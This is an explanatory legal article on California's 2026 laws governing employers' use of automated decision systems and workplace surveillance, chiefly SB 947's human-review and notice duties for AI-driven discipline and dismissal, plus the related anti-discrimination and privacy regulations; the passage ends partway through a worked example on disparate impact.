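# California's 2026 laws on AI in employment decisions

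## Which bills on automated tools at work did California pass in August 2026?

In the last four days of August 2026, the California Legislature passed four bills on how employers use software and sensors to manage staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed all four on 30 September. Senate Bill (SB) 947 limits the role of automated systems in discipline and dismissal. Assembly Bill (AB) 1883 bars employers from using AI to read employees' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems. AB 1331 bars surveillance in workplace bathrooms. SB 951 requires more detail in the notices that employers must already send before a large layoff, if automation is a substantial cause of the layoff.

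None of the four bills requires employers to tell candidates for jobs or promotions that software ranked them, or to have a person check the ranking. SB 947 requires notice and review only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone. SB 951 requires the employment department to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2028 on AI's effects on hiring, but it gives employers no new duties to applicants, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). AB 1018, a much broader bill that would have covered hiring and promotion, died on the Senate floor, so California's existing civil rights and privacy regulations still govern those decisions.

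SB 947 also forbids employers to use automated systems to break employment or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status (such as race, religion or disability), or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights. These bans apply to more than discipline and dismissal, so an employee might invoke them over a lost promotion, but they don't entitle that employee to notice or a review.

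The four laws are separate from the session's bills on whether and how AI may do the work of nurses, therapists or customer service agents. Those bills include AB 1979, SB 903 and AB 1609, which all appear in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a survey by the law firm Wiley.

### What is an automated decision system?

California lawmakers use the term automated decision system, or ADS, for software that helps make decisions about people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that these systems typically use AI to reduce a mass of data to a simple output, such as a score, that assists or replaces human judgment. The committee added that many of these decisions have low stakes, but some affect people's rights and opportunities.

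The signed text of SB 947, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that "issues simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation." The output must also assist or replace a human's discretionary decision, and the system must materially affect people.

The definition covers tools that only assist a decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by having a manager make the final decision. How heavily the manager relies on the output does affect which duties apply. The definition also covers data analytics, so the software need not contain anything that most people would call AI. A general chatbot that drafts a manager's disciplinary memo is a harder case. A page of prose is not clearly a simplified output, although a recommendation to dismiss within it probably is.

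The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity and access management tools (which control who may log in to which system), calculators, databases, datasets and other compilations of data. The list of exclusions does not mention spreadsheets. A spreadsheet that only stores records would presumably count as a compilation of data, but one with formulas that rank employees might not.

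A program that sorts 400 résumés from most to least promising is an ADS, even though SB 947 does not require notice or review for hiring decisions. According to *California Workplace AI*, a guide from the law firm Foley & Lardner, employers already use such tools to screen applicants, and in some cases the people who use them do not understand them well. A warehouse system that combines scanning speed and idle time into a productivity score is also an ADS. A delivery company's rule that flags drivers for suspension when their average customer rating falls below a set figure is probably one too, but SB 947 does not protect drivers who work as independent contractors because it covers only employees.

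It is less clear whether attendance-point systems are ADSs. Typically, an employee gets a point for each late arrival, and the system issues a warning when the points reach a set total. The California Employment Law Report (2026), a law firm's blog, counted systems that automatically generate write-ups or dismissals from such points as ADSs, along with scheduling software that flags unreliable employees and camera analytics that score productivity. That reading is plausible because the warning is a classification that affects the employee. But an employer could answer that adding up late arrivals is what a calculator does, and the text does not define where arithmetic becomes data analytics. Employers who want to avoid litigating the question will probably treat these systems as covered.

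SB 947 has a separate and broader term, "ADS output," for any data, assumptions, predictions, scores, recommendations, decisions or conclusions the system generates. The duty to have a human check the result applies to ADS output.

Much of the data these tools use comes from monitoring employees. In its analysis of AB 1883, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described employers tracking staff with cameras, motion scanners, radio-frequency badges, Bluetooth beacons and keystroke loggers. It reported that some workplaces use webcams to capture eye movements and facial expressions and judge whether employees are paying attention. AB 1883 and AB 1331 regulate each of these devices as a "workplace surveillance tool," which means roughly anything that collects data on employees other than a person watching them.

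A workplace can have both a surveillance tool and an ADS. A badge reader that records when people arrive is a surveillance tool, and the stored arrival times are a database, which SB 947 does not cover. A program that turns those times into a reliability score is an ADS. The four laws therefore cover different technologies. AB 1883 applies only to surveillance tools that use AI, AB 1331 applies to surveillance tools whether or not they use AI, and SB 951 covers AI and "other automated technology" that replaces jobs.

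### How a California bill becomes law

The Legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. A bill starts in one house, where committees on its subject hear it first. The Appropriations Committee then considers its cost to the state, and the whole house holds a floor vote. The second house repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The bill then goes to the Governor, who had until 30 September 2026 to sign or veto bills passed by the end of August. The Secretary of State files each signed bill as a numbered chapter of that year's laws, so lawyers call the final text "chaptered."

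SB 947 went through all of these steps, according to the history in LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it on 2 February, the year after Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7. Two Senate policy committees approved it in April. The Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money, and released it ten days later by 5 votes to 2. The Senate passed it 29–9 on 19 May. Three Assembly policy committees approved it in June, and it spent another eight days on a suspense file in August. The Assembly amended it on 21 August and passed it on 30 August, and the Senate concurred the next day, the last of the session. Lawmakers amended the text eight times in all.

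California's legislative sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second. AB 1331 and AB 1018 date from February 2025. The Senate moved them to its inactive file on 13 September 2025 and took them up again on 21 August 2026.

### The four laws and two bills that failed

| Bill | Author | Subject | Final votes | Chapter (2026) | Operative date | Outcome |
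|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Jerry McNerney | Automated systems in discipline and dismissal | Assembly 53–14, Senate 28–10 | 859 | 1 July 2027 | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| AB 1883 | Isaac Bryan | AI that reads emotions or collects neural data | Senate 28–9, Assembly 56–8 | 853 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| AB 1331 | Sade Elhawary | Surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Senate 28–5, Assembly 61–7 | 851 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 30 September 2026 |
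| SB 951 | Eloise Gómez Reyes | Notice of layoffs caused by automation | Assembly 56–15, Senate 29–10 | 860 | 1 January 2027 | Signed 30 September 2026 |
| AB 1018 | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Automated decisions on jobs, housing, school admissions and more | Assembly 50–16 (June 2025), no Senate vote | None | None | Died on the Senate floor, 31 August 2026 |
| AB 1898 | Nick Schultz | Advance notice of AI tools at work | No floor vote | None | None | Held in committee, 14 May 2026 |

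For each of the four laws, the second vote is the concurrence vote. The Senate counts for SB 947 and SB 951 come from the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2026). LegiScan's roll call lists 29 ayes for SB 947's concurrence, but the official record lists 28.

The votes on SB 947, AB 1883 and SB 951 followed party lines, the California Farm Bureau reported in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026). Democrats held supermajorities in the Legislature. The Farm Bureau opposed all three bills because of the burden on employers, while unions supported them. Unions had begun a renewed push for rules on workplace AI early in the year, according to Oxford (2026) in *California Unions Lobby for Workplace AI Rules*.

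AB 1331 met less opposition at the end. The Assembly had passed a broader version 55–15 in June 2025. By August 2026, amendments had narrowed the bill to workplace surveillance in bathrooms. The roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Workplace surveillance* (2026) show that the noes fell to seven and that Republicans Carl DeMaio and Josh Hoover voted in favor.

Only SB 947 sets its own starting date. Employers have to comply with the other three laws six months earlier, because a California law without an urgency clause or a date of its own takes effect on the following 1 January. In the Labor Code, SB 947 starts at section 1520, AB 1331 at 1560 and AB 1883 at 1580. The section numbers are needed to tell AB 1331 and AB 1883 apart, because the signed texts in CalMatters' *AB 1331* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) each create a "Part 5.8." SB 951 instead amends Cal-WARN, the existing California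 law that requires 60 days' written notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures.

AB 1018 came much closer to passage than AB 1898. Bauer-Kahan held it over in September 2025, which left time for talks with the Governor and more than 70 opponents, CalMatters (2025) reported. Senators amended it again on 28 August 2026 and two days later moved it to third reading, the stage at which the Senate votes. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* (2026) lists no vote or other action after that, and the session closed on 31 August. AB 1898 would have required employers to give workers 90 days' written notice before deploying an AI tool, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1898 (Schultz)* (2026). It never got out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

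Some published descriptions of these bills are outdated because the bills were amended repeatedly. While SB 947 awaited the Governor's decision, the California Employment Law Report told employers that the bill would ban systems that predict a worker's beliefs, personality or emotional state, and that workers could sue under it. The chaptered text contains neither provision. The California Farm Bureau wrote in September that AB 1883 would let employees sue, but amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee had already removed that provision, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* noted. Amendments also narrowed SB 951. An early draft required 90 days' notice whenever automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The signed law keeps Cal-WARN's existing 60 days and changes what the notice must contain.

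## What must an employer do before software can get someone disciplined or fired?

From 1 July 2027, SB 947 bars California employers from disciplining or dismissing an employee based solely on the output of an automated decision system. An employer that relies mainly on the output must have a person check it first and must give the employee a written notice with the decision. If the output is only one consideration among several, the law requires neither. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, DLA Piper, 2026), no other US state bans sole reliance, although some state laws and rules already attach duties to relying mainly on such output.

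### Which employers and workers does SB 947 cover?

The duties apply to private employers of any size and to nearly all public ones. The signed text, which CalMatters reproduces, defines an employer as a person who employs anyone, or who controls anyone's "wages, hours, or working conditions," directly or through someone else. The definition names the state government, cities, counties, school districts, transit districts and the California State University. The University of California has to comply only if its regents agree. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that there is no minimum headcount. Some union contracts and federal aviation and defense work are exempt.

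The definition also includes labor contractors, which supply workers to other businesses. Suppose a staffing agency places someone in a warehouse, and the warehouse's software recommends removing that person. Both companies are probably employers, because the warehouse controls the working conditions and the agency is a labor contractor. The text doesn't specify which of them must do the check or send the notice, so they will probably want to decide that in their contract.

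The law protects only employees. Until 21 August 2026, the bill protected "workers," a term that included independent contractors, and it covered "deactivation" as well as discipline and dismissal. In their 30 June analysis, also on the CalMatters page, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff took deactivation to mean ending a contractor's relationship with a company. The August amendments removed contractors and deactivation from the bill's duties. They also shortened the definition of an employer, which had included anyone who controls a worker's "access to work or job opportunities," as a gig-work app does.

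When an app closes a delivery driver's account over low ratings, SB 947 gives the driver a right to a human check, a notice and a description of the data only if the driver is legally an employee. Most are not, because Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure, lets ride-hailing and delivery companies treat their drivers as contractors. The Assembly's floor analysis of the amended bill still cited an Uber Eats driver who lost access to the app because of ethnically biased facial recognition and had no effective way to challenge the suspension, though the signed law would not help a contractor in the same position in California.

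The signed text nevertheless uses the words "worker" and "deactivation," without defining either. Section 1522(a)(3), which bars employers from using a system to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights, still protects "a worker." Section 1526.1(c), a burden-of-proof clause that the August amendments added, refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision." A contractor might argue that the Legislature meant "worker" to be broader than "employee," since courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. The contractor could add that the text defines "employ" as "engage, suffer, or permit to work," and that companies engage contractors.

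That argument would be hard to win. The Senate's floor analysis lists the removal of contractors and deactivations among the Assembly's changes, so both words look like drafting mistakes. California's wage orders also use the phrase "engage, suffer, or permit to work," but courts that apply it still distinguish employees from genuine contractors.

The stray word "deactivation" could matter more to employees. Read literally, the clause puts the burden of proof on an employer that used a system for discipline or deactivation, but not on one that used it for a non-disciplinary dismissal. The Senate's analysis paraphrased the clause as if the word were "termination," and a court would probably read it that way too.

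### One dismissal, handled in three ways

A warehouse might record when its pickers (the employees who collect goods for orders) badge in and how many items they scan per hour. Software turns these records into attendance and productivity scores, then recommends dismissing one picker because both scores are below the company's cutoff.

**The recommendation takes effect automatically.** The system sends a termination letter, takes the picker off the schedule and then notifies the manager. The employer has relied solely on the system, which SB 947 forbids. Checking the scores the following week would not make the dismissal lawful. The employer also couldn't write an accurate notice, because the notice must state that a human reviewed the decision.

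The result should be the same if the manager clicks "approve" after looking only at the recommendation. A human has technically made the decision, but nothing besides the output supports it. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought this would rarely happen, reasoning that unless a system can fire people by itself, someone has to interpret its output, and a supervisor will draw on some real experience of the employee. This seems optimistic for a manager with 200 pickers on three shifts. By that reasoning, an employer could also easily deny sole reliance, since the manager only has to recall something else about the picker that played a part.

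The Assembly's floor analysis described the case of a California software developer whose employer's system terminated him because of a data error and cut off his access to the office and his workstation, without human involvement. He missed three weeks of paid work before the company resolved it. The signed definition of an automated decision system might not cover this case, although the ban seems made for it. The definition excludes identity and access management tools, and a program that acts on a mistaken record might not issue a "score, classification, or recommendation."

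**The manager mainly follows the recommendation.** The manager finds it convincing and decides to dismiss the picker largely because of the two scores. SB 947 allows this if the employer has a human corroborate the result before acting. The employer must also give the picker a post-use notice with the decision and, if the picker asks, describe the data the system used.

**The manager treats the recommendation as one item among several.** Two shift leads have complained about damaged goods, the picker received a written warning in April, and the manager has seen the problem firsthand. The low scores are consistent with this evidence but aren't the main reason for the decision. None of the three duties applies, and the picker may never find out that the scores existed.

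| Duty under SB 947 | Takes effect automatically | Manager mainly follows it | One item among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dismissal allowed? | No | Yes, after a human corroborates it | Yes |
| Human check | A later check does not cure the violation | Required | Not required |
| Post-use notice | Employer could not write an accurate one | Required | Not required |
| Description of data, on request | Probably required, since sole reliance is also primary | Required | Not required |

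Public descriptions of the law often don't distinguish between the last two columns. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) announced that employers would need human oversight whenever they use a system "to assist" in discipline or dismissal. That would include the manager who weighs the scores along with the complaints and the warning. The signed text requires the check only when the employer relies primarily on the system.

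The same duties apply to discipline, which SB 947 does not define. The term surely includes suspensions and demotions, and probably written warnings. It is less likely to include a poor evaluation or a worse schedule. An earlier draft's definition of "employment-related decision" listed discipline separately from performance evaluations, work schedules and the assignment of work, which suggests that legislators considered them different, though the August amendments deleted that definition. A warehouse whose system gives low-scoring pickers fewer hours could therefore argue that it hasn't disciplined anyone.

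"Termination" is also undefined, and nothing limits it to dismissals for fault. If the warehouse has to cut 30 jobs and picks the employees with the lowest scores, it appears to be making termination decisions, so it should have someone check each of those scores.

### What does the human check involve?

The employer must "direct a human to corroborate the decision." That person can use the data behind the output or other relevant information. The text lists five kinds: evaluations by supervisors or managers, personnel files, the employee's work product, peer reviews, and witness interviews, which may include relevant online customer reviews.

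Employers may use any of these or none. CDF Labor Law told employers that a manager or human resources employee "will need to review" all five, but under the text, supporting information only "may include" them. In the picker's case, someone must probably at least open the badge log and scan records and confirm that they support the scores. The reviewer doesn't have to speak to the shift leads or the picker.

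As late as July, the bill required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The Judiciary Committee's staff read a similar June draft as requiring a reasonable investigation and at least one piece of evidence beyond the output. The August amendments removed the investigation requirement and allowed the reviewer to work from the data behind the output, so an employer may no longer need any outside evidence. Checking that data should catch a mixed-up badge or a miscalculated average, but it could easily miss the reason for a low score, such as a faulty scanner or a month spent in an aisle of heavy goods.

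The text is inconsistent about what the reviewer must confirm. One sentence requires a human to corroborate "the decision," while the next refers to corroborating "the ADS output." The badge log might prove that the picker was late nine times, which supports the attendance score, but it wouldn't show whether nine late arrivals justify dismissal when other pickers kept their jobs after twelve. A careful reviewer would check both the score and the decision to dismiss.

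SB 947 does not require the reviewer to be trained, independent or authorized to overrule the manager, so the manager who wants to dismiss the picker could do the review. The employer also does not have to keep a record of it. CDF Labor Law nevertheless advised employers to use a trained decision-maker and to document the review. That is sensible, because an employer may later have to prove that the review took place.

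The law's wording doesn't require the supporting evidence to be independent of the software. A personnel file may contain warnings that the same system generated, and a supervisor may have copied an evaluation from its dashboard. The wording also doesn't rule out confirming one system's output with another's, as long as a human makes the comparison. A reviewer who relied on such evidence would have followed the wording without learning much about the worker.

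The employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer has found "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading." If the reviewer discovers that six of the picker's nine late arrivals fell on mornings when a supervisor had approved a later start, the badge times are correct but the score is misleading, so the employer has to set it aside. There is no exception for trivial errors. Taken literally, one misread badge in three months would exclude the score, although the warehouse could presumably correct the record and run the system again.

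Even when this rule excludes the score, the manager can still dismiss the picker because of the damaged goods and the April warning. The employer would not then have relied primarily on the system, so it would owe the picker no notice. The rule also depends on how thoroughly the reviewer investigates. It bars use of the score only once the reviewer concludes that the score is "incomplete" or "misleading", and a reviewer who reads only the badge log will not see the approved late starts.

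The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the June draft, saying that employers use these systems where supervisors cannot watch everyone. It argued that the bill would effectively bar the systems from personnel decisions, because employers would have to corroborate "every single output" independently. The August amendments addressed much of this objection. A warehouse can score thousands of pickers every day without checking any of the results. It must check a score only when it plans to discipline or dismiss someone mainly because of it, and it can use its own records to do so.

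The law has no exception for emergencies. If a system flags a warehouse worker for suspected theft, the employer may want the worker off the site within the hour. It would be hard to argue that an unpaid suspension isn't discipline, so a person would have to look at the evidence first, though that might take only a few minutes. The employer could also suspend the worker on full pay while it investigates and argue that this is a precaution, not discipline.

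### What does the employee find out?

An employer that primarily relied on a system must give the employee the post-use notice at the same time as the decision. The notice must be separate from other documents, so a sentence in the termination letter is not enough. It must be written in plain terms and in the language the employer normally uses to communicate with employees. An email, a hyperlink or another easy-to-use written format will do.

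The notice has to contain four things:

- a statement that the employer primarily relied on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss the employee
- a statement that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- contact details for a human who can provide more information about the decision and about the right to a description of the data
- a statement that the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using these rights

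The picker's notice therefore doesn't have to include the scores, the reason for the dismissal, the name of the software or the evidence that the reviewer used. It arrives after the employer has decided, and SB 947 creates no right to appeal. The contact person must be human but doesn't need the power to change anything. The second statement is probably the most useful part of the notice, because the employer must state in writing that someone did the check, and an employer that skipped it would have to send a false notice or none.

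If the picker asks for more information, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the picker's own data that the system used, without identifying customers or other employees. The July draft would have required far more: a copy of the data from the previous 12 months, the system's specific output, the supporting evidence, the names of the product and its vendor, and any completed impact assessments. But the draft allowed only one request every 12 months, a limit that the signed text removed.

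The text doesn't define "meaningful" or "objective," and it sets no deadline for the reply. The warehouse might write that the system used badge times and scan counts from March to May, or it might list each late arrival and each week's scan rate. The word "meaningful" favors the more detailed reply, because the picker can't spot an error if told only the categories of data. The employer could still refuse to disclose the final recommendation, because the system produced it but did not use it. Whether the employer could also withhold the two scores is arguable. If the system based its recommendation on them, they were among the data it used.

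SB 947 does not require employers to tell employees about a system before using it. SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, would have required this notice, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the difference among the ways SB 947 is narrower. Under SB 947 alone, the picker might first hear of the scoring system on the day they are fired.

Separate state privacy regulations partly fill the gap. From 1 January 2027, they require businesses to give notice before they process personal information with technology that "replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making," as Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws* explained. This test differs from primary reliance, so a company could meet one without meeting the other.

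### When does an employer "primarily" rely on software?

The human check, the notice and the right to a description all depend on the word "primarily," which SB 947 does not define. The bill gives no percentage or examples and doesn't direct any agency to write regulations on the point. The Judiciary Committee's staff acknowledged "some ambiguity" about how anyone would prove that an employer relied solely or primarily on a system rather than treating it as one factor among many.

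"Primarily" could mean that the output counted for more than the other evidence, or that the employer would not have made the same decision without it. These readings can give different answers. Suppose the low scores prompt the manager to open the picker's file, and the file contains enough complaints to justify dismissal. The complaints counted for more in the decision, but the manager would never have looked at them without the scores. The more natural reading is probably that the manager relied primarily on the complaints, because the statute is about what the employer relied on to make the decision, not what started the inquiry.

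SB 947 is harder to apply when an employer combines several tools, because it refers to "an ADS" in the singular. A warehouse manager might give equal weight to one program that tracks attendance, another that tracks scan rates and a third that analyzes camera footage. No single system would then be the primary basis for a dismissal, even though software supplied all of the evidence. An investigator could treat the three programs as one system, particularly if they feed a single dashboard, but that would be harder if they were separate products from separate vendors. A supervisor's written evaluation raises a similar problem if most of it repeats the scores, because on paper it is a human judgment.

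The employer makes the first judgment about whether it relied primarily on the software. If the manager records that the scores were "one factor," the warehouse sends no notice, and the picker has little reason to suspect that software was involved or to complain to the Labor Commissioner. But once someone has shown that the employer used the software, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it complied with the law.

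A cautious employer could do the check and send the notice in every close case at little cost. But sending the notice means telling a person who has just lost a job that the decision came mainly from software, and some employers will prefer to argue that it didn't.

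## What protects applicants and employees from discrimination by automated tools?

Section 1522(a) of SB 947 applies to every kind of decision, not only discipline and dismissal. It bars employers from using an automated decision system to:

- violate labor, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law, or prevent compliance with it
- infer an employee's protected status
- predict and punish a worker's exercise of legal rights

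SB 947's ban on breaking other laws is its only provision that clearly covers job applicants, and it prohibits only what was already illegal. Applicants depend mainly on two sets of state regulations for protection, both of which predate SB 947. The Civil Rights Council's rules on discrimination have been in force since 1 October 2025. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from 1 January 2027.

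### Which of SB 947's bans could protect an applicant?

The signed text on CalMatters defines an employee as "any person employed by an employer" and does not mention applicants, but the three bans differ in whom they protect.

SB 947's ban on using an automated decision system (ADS) to violate other laws does not specify whom it protects. The Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids discrimination in hiring, so an employer that uses a résumé-ranking program to discriminate against applicants would also violate SB 947. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists such a program as an ADS under a similar definition, which state agencies use to report their high-risk systems. An employer could argue that the Legislature meant to protect only employees, but a court would have to read that limit into the text. The ban mainly allows the Labor Commissioner and public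 prosecutors to act against violations, and adds a $500 penalty.

The same ban covers violations unrelated to discrimination, such as an employer using scheduling software that leaves no time for the meal breaks that state law requires.

The ban on inferring protected status uses the word "employee," so it probably doesn't protect an applicant whose ethnicity a program guesses from a name or a video interview. For employees, it forbids the inference itself, so a system that flags which cashiers are probably pregnant would violate it even if no manager acted on the flag. The California Civil Rights Council's *Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2024) lists FEHA's protected characteristics, which include race, sex, age, disability, medical condition, genetic information, marital status, reproductive health decisions and veteran status.

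This ban could also make it harder to test for bias. An employer that doesn't know its employees' race may estimate it from surnames and addresses to see whether a promotion tool favors one group. Read literally, SB 947 might forbid that. The employer's best argument is that a program used only for an audit isn't an ADS, because it doesn't help anyone make decisions about individuals.

The ban on punishing the exercise of legal rights protects "a worker," an undefined term that a contractor might also invoke. An employer might, for example, reject applicants whom a program flagged for helping organize a union at their last job. Those applicants are workers in the ordinary sense, but "worker" may be left over from earlier drafts. They have a safer argument under the ban on breaking other laws, because federal labor law already forbids refusing to hire people over union activity. The wording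 also suggests that an employer must both predict and take adverse action, so merely keeping a list of likely organizers might not violate the ban.

SB 947's burden-of-proof clause applies to the rules on discipline and dismissal but not to these three bans, so anyone who alleges a prohibited use has to prove it.

### The Civil Rights Council's regulations

FEHA prohibits employers with five or more employees from discriminating against applicants or employees. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Civil Rights Council writes the regulations under FEHA and adopted its rules on automated tools in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025), council members emphasized that the rules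 adapt the existing act and don't create new law. An employer that rejects women because of a biased program is liable, just as it would be if a biased recruiter had rejected them.

The regulations cover any computation that makes or assists a decision about an employment benefit, such as hiring or promotion, according to Data Protection Report's *California's Anti-Employment Discrimination Regulations Now Include AI* (2025). This definition is broader than SB 947's because the tool needn't issue a "simplified output." A chatbot that writes a page of prose about each candidate probably counts if a recruiter uses the page to choose.

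The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) gave two examples of how automated tools can discriminate. A hiring tool might reject women because it mimics the features of a mostly male workforce. An advertising system might show cashier jobs to women and taxi jobs to Black workers, so some people never learn of jobs they could have applied for. The Council also warned that a test, question or puzzle game that elicits information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry.

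The regulations also define a "proxy" as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Graduation year is a proxy for age, so deleting birth dates from the data would not protect an employer whose program gives lower scores to people who finished college in 1985.

**Vendors.** Many employers buy their screening software, and an applicant may be able to sue the company that made it if that company acted as the employer's agent. The California Supreme Court held in 2023, in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under FEHA if it has at least five employees. The regulations count an agent as an employer, and define an "agent" as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf in doing something that employers traditionally do, such as screening applicants. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination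 Rules for Automated-Decision Systems*, described this as expanding liability for agents that develop such technology, which is only partly right because *Raines* had already established that agents can be liable. Bloomberg Law reported that the Council also left the broader question of developers' liability to the Legislature.

A vendor that receives applications and sends back a shortlist is probably an agent, but one that sells a program for the employer to configure and run has a better argument that it only supplied a tool.

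Employers must keep employment records, including data from automated systems, for at least four years. Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations* lists selection criteria, relevant outputs and audit findings among these records. A rejected applicant knows only about their own rejection and usually needs the records on the other applicants to show a pattern of discrimination.

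**Bias testing.** Law firms disagree about whether the regulations require employers to test their tools for bias. Waddell, Rosenquist and two colleagues at the law firm Littler wrote in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the rules "require anti-bias testing", while Inside Privacy wrote that a lack of testing can be used as evidence against an employer.

 

Inside Privacy accurately reports that an employer doesn't break any rule just by failing to test its software. But if an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how recent and thorough the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. Testing can therefore hurt an employer's defense if the employer finds a problem and ignores it.

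The regulations don't require employers to tell applicants that software scored them. That duty, where it exists, comes from the privacy rules.

### The privacy agency's regulations

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents, including employees and job applicants, rights over the data that businesses hold about them. The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the act, and its board adopted rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in July 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. That deadline still stood on 20 November 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

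Many employers are not subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) or its rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The CCPA applies to a for-profit business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. School districts, nonprofit hospitals and most small companies therefore have no duties under the ADMT rules.

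The rules cover "significant decisions," which at work means hiring, assigning work, setting pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal. They also apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explained that substantial replacement means using the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

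- know how to use and interpret the output
- review the output and other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

Suppose a retailer receives 300 applications, and its program sends interview invitations to 80 applicants and rejections to the other 220. If recruiters read only the 80 successful applications, the rules apply because nobody has reviewed the rejections. The rules don't apply if a trained recruiter opens all 300 files, weighs the program's score for each applicant against the résumé, and can overrule the program.

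An earlier draft would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which might have included the second version of the retailer's process. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the definition after businesses and others commented. One commenter still complained that the rules could reach routine hiring platforms, but the agency disagreed in its *FSOR Appendix B*. Colorado's law, which also starts on 1 January 2027, covers any output that materially influences a decision, so it would probably apply to both versions.

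The narrower definition gives employers a reason to put a qualified person in charge of each rejection. This may prevent some errors, though experiments suggest that reviewers often follow biased recommendations. It also removes the applicant's right to notice.

SB 947 requires human review before a dismissal, but the reviewer needs neither training nor the power to change the decision, so the review may not satisfy the privacy agency's test. An employer may therefore comply with SB 947 and still be using ADMT under the agency's rules, which SB 947 expressly leaves in force.

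A covered business must give notice no later than when it collects the personal information that it plans to process with automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The retailer could put the notice on its application page. The notice must explain the specific purpose of the program, what kinds of information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part humans play and what rights the applicant has. The business can withhold trade secrets, but a vague statement that it uses technology to improve recruitment would not be enough.

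According to Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025), the right of access entitles a person to information about the program's logic, its specific output, the outcome of the decision and the role of any human in it. Under SB 947, a dismissed employee can demand only a description of the data. But applicants have to ask for the information, and the agency dropped a proposal that would have made businesses notify people of adverse decisions. A rejected applicant who overlooked the original notice may therefore never learn what the program did.

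**Opting out.** Businesses must generally let people opt out of ADMT and have the decision made some other way. They can instead offer an appeal to a human who has the authority to overturn the result. Hiring, work assignments and pay have further exceptions:

| Decision made by ADMT | Must the business offer an opt-out or a human appeal? |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Not if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination |
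| Assigning work or setting pay | Not if it uses the tool solely for that purpose, and the tool works without unlawful discrimination |
| Promotion | Yes |
| Demotion, suspension or dismissal | Yes, although SB 947 will forbid sole reliance on an ADS for these from July 2027 |

An employee denied a promotion by an automated tool can insist on some human involvement, but an applicant rejected by a similar tool may not have that right. AB 1018, which failed, would have covered both decisions.

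The retailer would have trouble relying on the hiring exception without evidence that its program doesn't discriminate, but the agency didn't require a bias test. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must assess the privacy risks and, by 1 April 2028, send the agency a summary and an attestation that they did the required assessments. The agency deleted a requirement to identify certain evaluations and safeguards in those assessments. Under the final rules, a business "may consider" policies, procedures and training to ensure that the technology works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

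Applicants can't sue over violations of the ADMT rules. The agency and the Attorney General enforce the rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation and $7,500 per intentional violation, according to Akin Gump's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state adjusts these base amounts for inflation.

### When does a gap between groups amount to discrimination?

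Suppose that 200 of the retailer's 300 applicants are men and 100 are women. The program advances 60 of the men (30%) and 20 of the women (20%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.67.

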